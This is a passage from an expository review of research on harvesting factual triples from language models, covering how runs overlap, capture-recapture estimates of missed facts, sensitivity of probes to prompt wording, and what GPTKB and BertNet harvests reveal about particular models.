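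| Language, translated into English | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 0.06 | 28% |
| Model (finished runs only) | 6 of 12 | 1,122 | 0.27 | 50% |

Neither the starting entity nor the temperature made much difference. Language made a large one. Among the runs that ended, the number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 6,016 in Russian, although machine translation makes the overlap between languages look lower than it is. On average, two runs of different models overlapped almost as much as two runs of the same model, though three of the 15 pairs behind the first average compare a model with itself, which raises it slightly. So if an entity appears in a harvest from Llama but not in one from GPT, the difference may well disappear when somebody repeats the harvests.

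To see why entities go missing, Giordano and Razniewski picked 20 at random that were in the first Babylon run but not in the second. Five were in the second run under slightly different names, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", and two appeared as literals instead of entities. The other 13 were missing because the second run lacked the entity or the relation that had led to them in the first. One of the 13 was Yahweh, and GPT-4.1-mini surely has some knowledge of him.

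Two of the ten runs produced the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a monster from the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, and the other eight produced none. GPT-4.1-mini seems to have had a stable answer, but the other eight runs either did not query the Celestial Bull or used another name for it, such as the Bull of Heaven.

Keeping only what several runs have in common gives a more stable result. When Giordano and Razniewski compared the entities shared by three runs with those shared by three others, the near matches rose from 58 to 75 percent. But each of the three groups of runs they tried had only 564 to 689 entities in common, well under half the number in a single run. The shared entities are also likely to be the famous ones, since overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata. Intersection is therefore better suited to finding a model's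 most reliable statements than its obscure ones.

### Estimating what no run has found

The overlap between runs also allows a rough estimate of how much they all missed. Giordano and Razniewski do not attempt one, but ecologists have a standard method for such cases, called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. With catches of $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish and $m$ marked fish in the second, the estimated total is

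$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two runs have $n$ entities each and a Jaccard similarity of one third, then $m = n/2$, so $N \approx 2n$. The pool for Babylon would then be about twice the size of one run, or 3,300 entities. The same calculation gives 1.7 times one run for the sitcom and 1.5 times for the DAX.

The estimate rests on three false assumptions: that the runs are independent, that each entity has only one name, and that every entity is equally likely to turn up. Famous entities turn up in nearly every run, which increases the overlap and makes the pool look too small. Synonyms make it look too large, because two runs can return the same temple under different names, and it is then counted twice. Synonyms are also common. In GPTKB Studio, the Babylon runs with Llama 3.3 used an average of 1,195 names for what the program counted as 662 entities.

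Giordano and Razniewski's ten Babylon runs had 11,671 triples on average, and any two runs shared about 4,200, which gives an estimated pool of roughly 32,000 triples. But the ten runs together contained 53,320 different triples, so the estimate was much too low, at least if rewordings count as different. Of these, 32,461 appeared in only one run, or about 3,200 per run, and an eleventh run would probably have added nearly that many new ones.

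The pool contains whatever the model would eventually list in response to this prompt, including things it makes up, so it is also not the same as the model's knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski did not check whether the triples were true.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, checked each item before counting it, to exclude those the model had made up. They asked models to name 20 mathematical theorems at a time, 30,000 times over, and kept those they could find on Wikipedia or in two mathematical databases. They counted names that led to the same page as one theorem. They then used a refinement of the Good-Turing estimator to estimate how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. This method relies on the items that turned up only once or twice, because many rare items in a sample suggest many more outside it.

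GPT-4o named 702 theorems, with an estimated total of 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 named more, 868, but had a lower estimated total of 1,064. Across nine models, the theorems named made up 19 to 84 percent of the estimated total. These totals still depend on the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated total was 201 theorems, surely far fewer than it could state if asked about each one by name.

### Missing reverse statements

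Some gaps are visible in the harvest itself. If it contains the triple (A, spouse, B), it should also contain (B, spouse, A). *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* examines the 20 most frequent symmetric relations in GPTKB v1.5. "Sibling" was the most complete, with 23 percent of its triples present in both directions, followed by "spouse" with 16 percent. In the first GPTKB, only about 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples had a counterpart.

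Asking again fills few of these gaps. In the audit, when GPT-4.1 was asked again about 100 of the missing spouse statements, it gave the expected name in 9 percent of cases, an empty answer in 13 percent, and a made-up answer in the rest. Most of the gaps therefore don't come from a harvest that ended too early or lists of facts that were too short. GPT-4.1 could name B when asked about A, but usually not A when asked about B, a pattern known as the reversal curse.

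The audit concludes that GPT-4.1 cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. But the researchers only asked it to name people's spouses, and it could easily fail at that while knowing that marriage is symmetric. Some of the original statements were probably also false, since about a fifth of the triples in v1.5 are, and an empty answer about an invented marriage is not a failure. In other cases, GPT-4.1 may have seen B mentioned only as A's spouse, so B's name alone is not enough for it to recall A.

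The missing statements count against coverage only if the two directions are separate facts. If they are one fact, the harvest already contains it, and a simple rule could add the reverse triple. That triple would be as true as the original, but GPT-4.1 would not have stated it, so adding it would make the collection more complete but less faithful to the model.

### What a missing triple shows

The best recent evidence that models hold facts they fail to state comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They then tested recall by asking four questions without the passage, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored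 95 to 98 percent of the facts by the first test, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer immediately. Writing out their reasoning first let models recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. A fact counted as recalled only if the model passed all four questions, but it counted as stored if the model passed either of the two tests that included the passage. The passage may also have helped the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. Still, the strongest models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for rare facts. A GPTKB prompt gives even less help than a direct question, because it supplies only an entity's name and perhaps a short description. A harvest is therefore most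 likely to miss obscure facts, which are the ones that make it worth having.

A missing triple is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact, because a harvest contains only part of what the model could state. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model knows a certain fact, and the harvest contains half of what the model could state. If the fact isn't in the harvest, the chance falls only to 67 percent. If the harvest contains a tenth of what the model could state, it falls to 78 percent.

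A fact's absence from ten harvests is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than absence from one, but not ten times as strong, because all ten may share a prompt that never brings out that kind of fact. An empty answer about an entity is better evidence than the entity never coming up, because the program did query the model about it. Even then, the model may have been declining to answer, as GPT-5.4 apparently did when asked about people. If an auditor is looking for a rumour about a particular mayor and finds nothing in the harvest, the next step is to ask the model about the mayor directly, in more than one way.

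## Whether a triple reflects the model or the wording of the prompt

Asking a model directly can show whether it will state a fact, but it may answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with the fact. The entity's name may suggest the answer, the answer may be common enough to be a safe guess, or the prompt may contain a clue. Researchers first measured these effects on BERT and similar models, mostly between 2019 and 2021. Those models are now outdated, but BertNet's triples came from models of the same generation, and many of the controls from that time also work on newer models.

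### Guessing from names and common answers

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT-base for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane. BERT-base seems to have guessed from the names, so its correct answer about Marais is weak evidence that it had learned anything about him.

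To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA questions with helpful names. They first dropped the 12 percent of questions where the name contains the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. They then asked BERT which language, city or country it associated with each part of a person's name, and dropped the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent. Names probably explain most of this drop, because a version of BERT that received a vector derived from Wikipedia in place of the name fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent. If the remaining questions were much harder, its score would probably have fallen further. The filter may also have removed some questions whose answers BERT knew, since BERT could have learned Marais's native language and also recognized his name as French.

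Common answers can raise a model's score in a similar way. On average, the five most common answers to a LAMA relation cover 48 percent of its questions. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test that has the same relations but in which each answer to a relation occurs equally often, so the top five cover under 8 percent. BERT-large's five most frequent predictions still made up 52 percent of its answers on the new test, compared with 58 percent on LAMA, and its score fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent.

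Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that BERT saw only a sentence like "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution when it could see the subjects. They call this guided guessing, because the template suggests a range of answers and the subject only moderately influences the choice. But BERT used the subject to some extent, since always giving the most common answer would have scored under 2 percent on the new test. Some of the drop may also have come from the new test's rarer answers, which BERT had probably seen less often in training.

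Newer models also guess facts from names, as DeepSeek V3.2 did for the nonexistent International Airport of Andorra. The prompts in the first two GPTKB harvests gave little more than a name, so the resulting triples probably include many such guesses about obscure people.

Even when the answer is a guess, the triple (Daniel Ceccaldi, native language, Italian) correctly records how BERT completes that sentence about him. It doesn't show that BERT learned a false claim about Ceccaldi, because BERT would presumably give the same answer for anyone with that surname. This distinction matters to someone investigating a rumour about a mayor. If the model produces the same accusation against an invented mayor with a similar name, it is probably not reproducing a rumour about the real one.

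### Prompts tuned to known facts

Some researchers use known facts to find prompts that work better than handwritten ones. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) took candidate prompts from Wikipedia sentences and made others by translating existing prompts into German and back. They kept those that scored best on a separate set of Wikidata facts. Their method, LPAQA, raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1 to 34.1 percent with one prompt per relation. They concluded that both scores were lower bounds on what the model knows, and that theirs was tighter.

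Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, took the same approach further and questioned this conclusion. Their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts a few vectors in the prompt to make the known facts as probable as possible. Vectors are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but the adjusted ones don't have to match real words. With these prompts, BERT-base scored 48.6 percent.

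In a control experiment, an untrained BERT with random weights scored 19.9 percent with OptiPrompt, compared with 50.8 percent for the trained BERT on the same questions. A random network contains no facts, so its correct answers must have come from the examples used to tune the prompt. Nearly all of these answers were the most common one for the relation. The examples also contain subtler patterns. A simple statistical classifier that learned only from them got 24.6 percent of LAMA right, partly by associating the word "football" in a subject's name with membership of FIFA.

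Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy facts, which at least one of three control models could predict after learning from the examples, and hard facts, which none of them could. Subtracting the random model's score from the trained BERT's would not give the amount of real knowledge, because the trained BERT may have learned some of the easy facts.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
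|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA, one prompt | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt scored 11.1 points higher than the handwritten prompts on all the facts but only 2.4 points higher on the hard ones, so most of that gain probably came from better guessing. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that BERT had learned facts that the handwritten prompts missed. This evidence still isn't conclusive, because the hard facts may follow patterns that the three control models failed to learn.

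A tuned prompt can look harmless and still skew a model's answers. When LPAQA changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT's share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, although "bishop" was correct only 27.3 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues found that the prompt "x was born in y" produced the correct place of work 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for "x used to work in y". The first prompt has the wrong meaning, but the cities it produces are closer to the test's most common answers.

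This problem is much smaller for the harvests described earlier. GPTKB doesn't tune its prompt to a list of correct answers. BertNet weights its prompts by how well they fit the seed pairs, but it can learn little about which answers are common from five pairs and a small set of ready-made prompts. The control with random weights is most useful when a method learns from hundreds of examples per relation, and the researcher must be able to replace the model's weights to run it.

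### Negated and misleading prompts

If a prompt draws out a fact, negating the prompt should change the answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" or a similar word to the LAMA questions. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For relations where many heads share a tail, such as place of birth, its top answer stayed the same after negation 45 percent of the time. It gave Paris a log-probability of −2.3 as the city where Marcel Oopa died and −2.4 as the city where he did not die.

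This result is understandable, because BERT had to fill the gap with something and people rarely write sentences about where somebody didn't die. BERT could also learn negation, since after extra training on artificial sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones without a mistake. But a harvest uses BERT without that training. The small effect of "not" may help explain why BertNet's search for things that an animal can do but is not good at returned (dog, fetch).

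In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze put a wrong answer in front of each question that BERT-large had answered correctly. BERT had correctly completed "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" with Moscow. When the prompt began with "Kiev?", it predicted Kiev with a probability of nearly 100 percent. For relations where many heads share a tail, a wrong answer that BERT already found fairly likely made it get 60 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 22 percent for a randomly chosen word. With 20 neutral sentences between the wrong answer and the question, BERT still got 41 percent wrong.

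Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT mostly matches its input to similar text instead of recalling facts. A milder interpretation is that a city mentioned once in a text is likely to appear again, so Kiev is a reasonable prediction for a model trained to fill gaps. BERT had still learned something that made it prefer Moscow when the prompt didn't mention Kiev. On either interpretation, the probability of an answer depends on what the model has learned and what else is in the prompt.

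### Asking in several ways

The usual remedy is to ask with several wordings and combine the answers. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which BERT has to name the developer of DirectX, a Microsoft product:

| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by ___" | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| "___ released the DirectX" | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
| "DirectX is created by ___" | −2.23 | −2.30 |

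The first prompt alone gives the wrong answer, but averaging the log-probabilities over all three gives the right one, with −2.07 for Microsoft and at best −2.18 for Intel. Averaging logarithms also penalizes any answer that is very unlikely with even one of the prompts. With many prompts and tuned weights, LPAQA reached 39.6 percent on LAMA, although some of that gain may again come from learning which answers are common.

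Combining the answers hides how much they disagree. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured this disagreement using 328 hand-checked prompts, such as "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on", for 38 relations. To make the task easier, they let the models choose only from the possible answers for each relation. They measured consistency on the 31 relations for which each subject should have a single answer.

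| Model | Right with the original prompt | Pairs of prompts with the same answer | Right with every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

By this measure, BERT-large gave two different answers for nearly four in ten pairs of prompts that mean the same thing. A triple extracted from a model of that generation with a single prompt could therefore easily be a result of how the prompt was worded.

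The last row of the table shows the limits of using agreement as evidence. A program that ignores the subject and always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. For facts that BERT-large got wrong with every prompt, 48.1 percent of pairs still agreed. Consistency alone can't show whether such an answer is a false claim that the model had learned or a guess that every wording encouraged.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the score of an answer $a$ with wording $i$ is the sum of three parts:

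$$s_i(a)=k(a)+b(a)+e_i(a)$$

Here $k$ is what the model has learned about this particular subject, $b$ is a bias that every wording shares, such as the pull of an Italian surname or a common answer, and $e_i$ is an accident of one wording. The average over $n$ wordings is

$$\bar{s}(a)=k(a)+b(a)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(a)$$

If the accidents are independent, averaging over ten wordings reduces their typical size by a factor of about three ($\sqrt{10}$). Averaging does not reduce the bias $b$, however many wordings are used. Paraphrases of one sentence are unlikely to have independent accidents, so averaging ten of them usually reduces the accidents by less than a factor of three. BertNet's consistency score is an average of this kind, so it has the same weakness.

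To remove the bias $b$, a researcher needs a comparison in which the bias stays the same and the knowledge changes. Hiding the subject, as Cao and colleagues did, shows how much the template contributes. The mutual information score that Feldman and colleagues used for commonsense knowledge subtracts that contribution. It doesn't correct for what the subject's name suggests, because hiding the subject also hides the name. To check for that, the researcher can ask the model what the name alone suggests, as Poerner and colleagues did, or ask about an invented person with a similar name.

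### Replacing the prompt with examples

Another approach is to remove the description of the relation. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Khan, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the model a list to continue, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". If the model has learned Einstein's birth year and can infer that the numbers are birth years, it should write 1879. The prompt has no wording that could be tuned or give away the answer. Khan and colleagues point out that a prompt like "x is elected y" can give away the answer because it rules out positions like professor that nobody is elected to.

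Across four models with downloadable weights, the method found 61 percent of the tested facts on average, compared with 45 percent for handwritten prompts and 32 percent for prompts collected automatically. Some of this gain came from showing the model what form of answer to write. When the models only had to give the right answer a higher probability than 99 alternatives, the method scored 78 percent and handwritten prompts 71 percent, so its lead shrank from 16 points to 7. This fits Cao and colleagues' earlier finding that examples mostly helped BERT recognize the type of answer, such as a city, and did little to help it choose the right city.

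The examples in the prompt have to be correct, and one or two are not enough. After a single example, Llama2-7B gave the wrong birth year, 2007, for the physicist Peter Grünberg. After four correct examples, it gave the right year, 1939, but when three of the four had false years, it gave 2007 again. With longer lists, the method worked fairly well even with examples that the model had not learned, but false examples still made it less reliable.

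Without a prompt, the model can still guess from names. A list of people and their native languages would probably encourage BERT to answer Italian for Ceccaldi. The examples also show the model which answers are common, and they can be ambiguous, since the years in a list of physicists and years might be for births or Nobel Prizes. The method also needs correct pairs for every relation. It therefore suits comparing models on known facts, as Khan and colleagues did with 49 models, and is less useful for extracting triples when the relations aren't chosen in advance.

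### Newer models

Wording seems to have a much smaller effect on recent models. In a study of stored and recalled facts, Calderon and colleagues phrased each question in two ways, one close to the Wikipedia source and one in more natural language. They ran 104 statistical comparisons across 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant effect of phrasing. They compared overall distributions of scores, so changes in individual answers may have cancelled out. Both versions were also clear, complete questions, which current chatbots are trained to answer, whereas BERT had to complete sentence fragments.

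The direction of the question still had an effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. A triple can therefore stay the same when the question is reworded and still depend on which entity the question starts from. This is a problem for harvests like GPTKB, which usually obtain a fact by asking about only one of its two entities.

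Other material in the prompt can also change the answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompts, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. For example, it had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Palis.

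Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is more robust if the model also answers related questions correctly. For Viana, these might concern the rest of his career. They wrote an average of about eight such questions for each of 2,000 facts and combined the results into a score:

$$S=\hat{p}_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of correct answers to the original question, and $\hat{p}_1$ to $\hat{p}_m$ are the shares for the $m$ related ones. If the model always gets the original question and two of four related questions right, and gets the other two right half the time, the score is about 0.71. If it gets any one of the related questions wrong every time, the score is zero.

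They tested this score on four open models, using questions that each model had at first answered correctly every time. They then added statements from other speakers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percent, depending on the model, for the 35 percent of questions with the highest scores, and by 23 to 29 percent for the 35 percent with the lowest. The difference persisted across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. All the models tested are smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact percentages may not apply to those.

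Repeated agreement looks even weaker as evidence after these results, since 30 identical answers to one question did not distinguish the robust facts from the fragile ones. But a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model never had the fact. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reconsider its answers, the drop for its low-scoring group shrank from 28.8 to 16.0 percent, so in many cases the right answer was evidently still available. Agreeing with several other speakers may also be reasonable if the model can't check who is right. Changed answers are more worrying when the added statements were true but irrelevant, such as facts about Palis's own career.

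The score has a serious drawback for someone studying a model's errors, because it rewards correctness rather than consistency. If a model had learned that Marie Curie was born in Kraków and answered every related question to match, its score would be zero. An auditor would need a version that checks whether the answers agree with each other, whether or not they are true.

### Whether a triple is a belief

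Hao and colleagues call triples beliefs when a model recognizes them consistently across prompts. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) apply a stricter standard in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that even a thermostat has beliefs, if a belief is just a state that carries information and is separate from any goal. But they also tested whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased, and whether its answers are consistent with each other's implications. They concluded that models had "belief-like qualities to only a limited extent". Their models are from the BERT era or shortly after, so this conclusion is weak evidence about GPT-5.

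Fierro and colleagues give two explicit definitions of belief. By the weaker one, a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it relative to the alternatives. By the stronger one, which they call belief+, the model must also believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the stronger definition Llama-3-8B does not believe that they are.

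The stronger definition is too strict to be very useful. Many people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalization with a few exceptions. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, either. Fierro and colleagues offer a looser definition, in which the related statements only have to be relevant and probably true. Llama-3 meets this definition in the platypus example.

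To count as knowledge, a belief must also be true, be justified or come from a process that aims at the truth, depending on the definition. In Fierro and colleagues' survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 54 percent of the philosophers said that language models did not know anything at the time, and 11 percent said that they did. Among the computer scientists, 34 percent said yes and 31 percent said no. Both groups mostly rejected a definition by which a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". In its most extreme form, this definition would mean that a model knows whatever it outputs, which is close to how Giordano and Razniewski use the word.

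People also usually expect beliefs to respond to evidence. A good test would therefore include relevant evidence, which should sometimes change the model's answer, and irrelevant remarks, which should not. Xu and colleagues' experiments test the effect of irrelevant remarks fairly well, but they count every change away from the correct answer as a failure, even when the prompt contains apparent evidence for a different answer.

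The harvests test very little of this. BertNet and LMCRAWL use several wordings, but GPTKB doesn't, and none of the three tests whether the model accepts what a triple implies or how it responds to evidence. Readers can look for inconsistencies in the finished GPTKB collections, where some statements that A is married to B lack the reverse. These gaps are hard to interpret, because Calderon and colleagues found that models can recognize reversed facts that they fail to produce. GPT-4.1 might accept that B is married to A if someone suggested it.

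One reply is that "belief" can mean just a stable disposition to give a certain answer, with no claim about understanding or experience. This is a reasonable use of the word, and recent work gives it some support. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred beliefs from models' behaviour and examined how well these predicted the models' outputs. They found it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and found that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable.

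Even on this reading, a triple from a single answer doesn't establish a belief, because one answer can't show that a disposition is stable. If GPT-5.1 believes that Calusa Beach is in Florida, its answers should reflect that when someone asks which state the beach is in, or which beaches are in Monroe County. Many GPTKB triples would probably pass this test, given how little phrasing affected the models in Calderon and colleagues' study. Triples about obscure subjects are more doubtful. A stable guess also counts as a belief on this reading. If BERT answers Italian for Ceccaldi in every wording, then it believes that his native language was Italian, even though it may have learned nothing about him. Calling this a belief is harmless as long as readers don't take it to mean that the model learned the claim from somewhere.

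Testing every triple would be expensive. Calderon and colleagues spent about $500, or 23 cents per fact, to test a leading model on 2,150 facts, with ten questions per fact and eight answers per question. At that price, checking the 100 million triples of GPTKB v1.5 would cost about $23 million, compared with $14,136 for harvesting them. Testing a random sample of 2,000 would cost under $500 and show what share of the triples are stable, but anyone relying on a particular triple would still have to test it separately.

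## What harvested triples have shown about particular models

A claim about a whole model can be accurate even if many of the triples behind it are unstable, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of triples. But if a procedure systematically favors certain people, topics or models, collecting more triples makes the result more precise without removing the bias. This matters for most of the claims researchers have made about particular models from triples.

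### Snapshots of a model in training

Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, trained a small RoBERTa from scratch on 15 GB of Wikipedia text and saved copies after one, three, five and seven epochs, or passes through the text. Each copy filled the gaps in sentences from the LAMA probe, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". A parser then turned the completed sentences into triples, and the triples formed a graph. To compare two graphs, Swamy and colleagues estimated their edit distance, the smallest number of entities and relations that one must add, remove or replace to turn one graph into the other. These are the distances to the graph of Facebook's fully trained RoBERTa, for sentences about birthplaces:

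| Model | Edit distance to RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Own RoBERTa, 1 epoch | 141.25 |
| Own RoBERTa, 3 epochs | 135.00 |
| Own RoBERTa, 5 epochs | 130.50 |
| Own RoBERTa, 7 epochs | 121.50 |
| DistilBERT | 28.50 |
| BERT-base | 16.50 |

The steady trend shows growing similarity to RoBERTa, which isn't the same as growing knowledge. If RoBERTa gives the wrong city for someone's birth, a copy that makes the same mistake becomes more similar to it. Swamy and colleagues also built a graph from the correct sentences. The distance to that graph, or the share of gaps filled correctly, would have measured learning more directly.

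People also wrote most of each sentence. In one about a Super Bowl ad for a Jason Bourne film, the model only has to fill in who paid for the ad, which was Sony. The parser then extracts (ad, shown by, The Super Bowl) and (ad, paid by, Sony). The model supplied only the word "Sony". The first triple comes entirely from the text people wrote, so it could appear in the graph of any model, even an untrained one.

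The distances are also uncertain. In an appendix, Swamy and colleagues give distances for the same birthplace sentences calculated another way, with DistilBERT 272 edits from RoBERTa and BERT 287. Those are about 10 and 17 times the main figures, and they make DistilBERT closer to RoBERTa than BERT is, reversing the main result. Size may also explain some of the distance between RoBERTa, which has 12 layers, and the copies they trained, which have 6. It can't explain most of it, because DistilBERT has 6 layers too.

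The snapshots give better evidence about grammar. In one set of 40 new triples, the model filled 23 of the gaps with function words such as "in" and "the" after one epoch of training, and 9 after three epochs. It apparently learned to put a noun in these gaps before it learned which noun, and this may explain some of the early fall in edit distance.

In *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Liu and Song (2020) gave their models complete sentences, with no words hidden. Their method finds the noun phrases in a sentence such as "Dylan is a songwriter" and links them through the words with the highest attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. This produces the triple (Dylan, is, songwriter). On a standard test of extraction from documents, six models had F1 scores between 28.1 and 29.7, compared with 27.1 for Stanford OpenIE,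 a conventional program that parses sentences.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models store more knowledge and that their method recovers it. But the largest model, GPT-2 XL, led by less than two points despite having more than ten times as many weights as the smallest. That is what one would expect if all six models were extracting the facts from the input text about equally well. A good control would be to change "songwriter" to "plumber" in the text and see whether the triple changes too. The method discards triples with low total attention, so it might reject some false sentences, but that would need testing.

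### Five models compared with BertNet

BertNet's triples are better evidence about the model, because the model supplies both entities. Hao and colleagues harvested 1,000 pairs per relation from each of five models and had crowd workers judge them:

| Model | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67% | 24% |
| BERT-base | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-large | 70% | 22% |
| RoBERTa-base | 70% | 22% |
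| RoBERTa-large | 73% | 20% |

They conclude that larger models and better pretraining both lead to better knowledge, and that distillation, the training by imitation that produced DistilBERT from BERT-base, also improves it. They suggest that distillation may have removed noise.

The averages hide large differences between relations. The detailed results cover 14 relations, which is enough to estimate how far each average gain could be due to the choice of relations:

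| Comparison | Average gain (points) | Standard error | Relations won, lost, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large over BERT-base | 6.9 | 2.1 | 13, 1, 0 |
| RoBERTa-large over RoBERTa-base | 2.9 | 3.7 | 10, 4, 0 |
| RoBERTa-base over BERT-base | 6.5 | 4.0 | 10, 4, 0 |
| RoBERTa-large over BERT-large | 2.4 | 4.3 | 9, 5, 0 |
| DistilBERT over BERT-base | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7, 6, 1 |

Only the first comparison is solid. RoBERTa-large's advantage over BERT-large would disappear without its 43-point gain on a single relation, "featured thing". RoBERTa was also trained on more text than BERT, so even a clear advantage wouldn't show that its training method was better.

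The claim about distillation is the weakest. DistilBERT did better than BERT-base on barely half of the relations, and its average depends heavily on gains of 21 points on two of them. One of these is "potential risk", where workers accepted 87 percent of DistilBERT's pairs and 76 percent of RoBERTa-large's. The published examples for DistilBERT include (viruses, virus transmission) and (serious offence, conviction), which are hard to call false but convey very little. A small model that produces obvious pairs could easily score higher than a larger one that produces more specific ones.

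Even a reliable difference in accuracy would not show which model has learned more, because accuracy is measured only on a fixed number of each model's top-ranked triples. Suppose that number is 1,000. One model has learned 900 correct pairs for a relation and ranks them all at the top. Another has learned 50,000, but 15 percent of its top 1,000 are wrong. The first model gets 90 percent and the second 85, although the second has learned over 50 times as many correct pairs.

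One could compare the models' capacity by counting how many pairs each produces before accuracy drops below some level, such as 70 percent. Hao and colleagues provide some of the necessary data for RoBERTa-large, whose larger harvests were less accurate but still added thousands of acceptable pairs. Without similar figures for the other four models, nobody can tell whether DistilBERT would fall below that level after fewer pairs than BERT-base.

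### Dates in the harvest from GPT-4.1

The most detailed description of one model, GPT-4.1, comes from *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, which analyzes the 100 million triples of GPTKB v1.5. Its best-supported finding concerns the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it had little or no training text. Among the 2.7 million triples with a readable date, the number per year peaks at 2020 and drops steeply around 2024. GPT-4.1 dated 232 people's deaths to 2024, fewer than 20 of them to June or later. OpenAI gives the cutoff as June 1, 2024.

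This is convincing because it is hard to explain in any other way. Well-known people die all year round, and neither the prompt nor the choice of entities would make GPT-4.1 leave out deaths from the autumn of 2024. OpenAI's stated cutoff is also an independent check. The method is not very precise, and would probably date a cutoff slightly too early. People keep writing about a death long after it happens, so GPT-4.1's training data would contain less text about a death in May 2024 than about one in 2022. The method could still be useful for a model whose developer doesn't publish a cutoff.

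Two years were surprisingly common among the dates: 1753 appeared in 2,934 triples and 1758 in 4,233. More than 80 percent of these triples have the relation "describedYear" and the scientific name of a plant or an animal as their head. Carl Linnaeus published the books that founded modern botanical and zoological naming in those two years. An open-ended harvest can turn up patterns like this, which few people would think to look for with a benchmark question.

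The audit also found tens of thousands of image file names, including 37,338 for logos and 32,443 for signatures, and concludes that GPT-4.1 has memorized some of them, probably from Wikipedia or Wikidata. This is plausible but unproven, because file names follow simple patterns and GPT-4.1 could have made up many of them. Checking a few hundred against the actual files on Wikipedia would be a quick way to find out.

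### Topics, nationalities and gender

People make up 19 percent of the entities in GPTKB v1.5, while films and companies make up about 2 percent each. In Wikidata, 38 percent of entities are scholarly articles and 10 percent are people. GPT-4.1 also often used relations such as "notableWork" and "notableFor", which require more judgment than a birth date does. These counts reliably describe what GPT-4.1 lists in answer to this prompt, but they are a skewed measure of what it knows, because the procedure follows names mentioned in earlier answers. An answer about a physicist is more likely to mention colleagues and universities than the titles of 40 journal articles.

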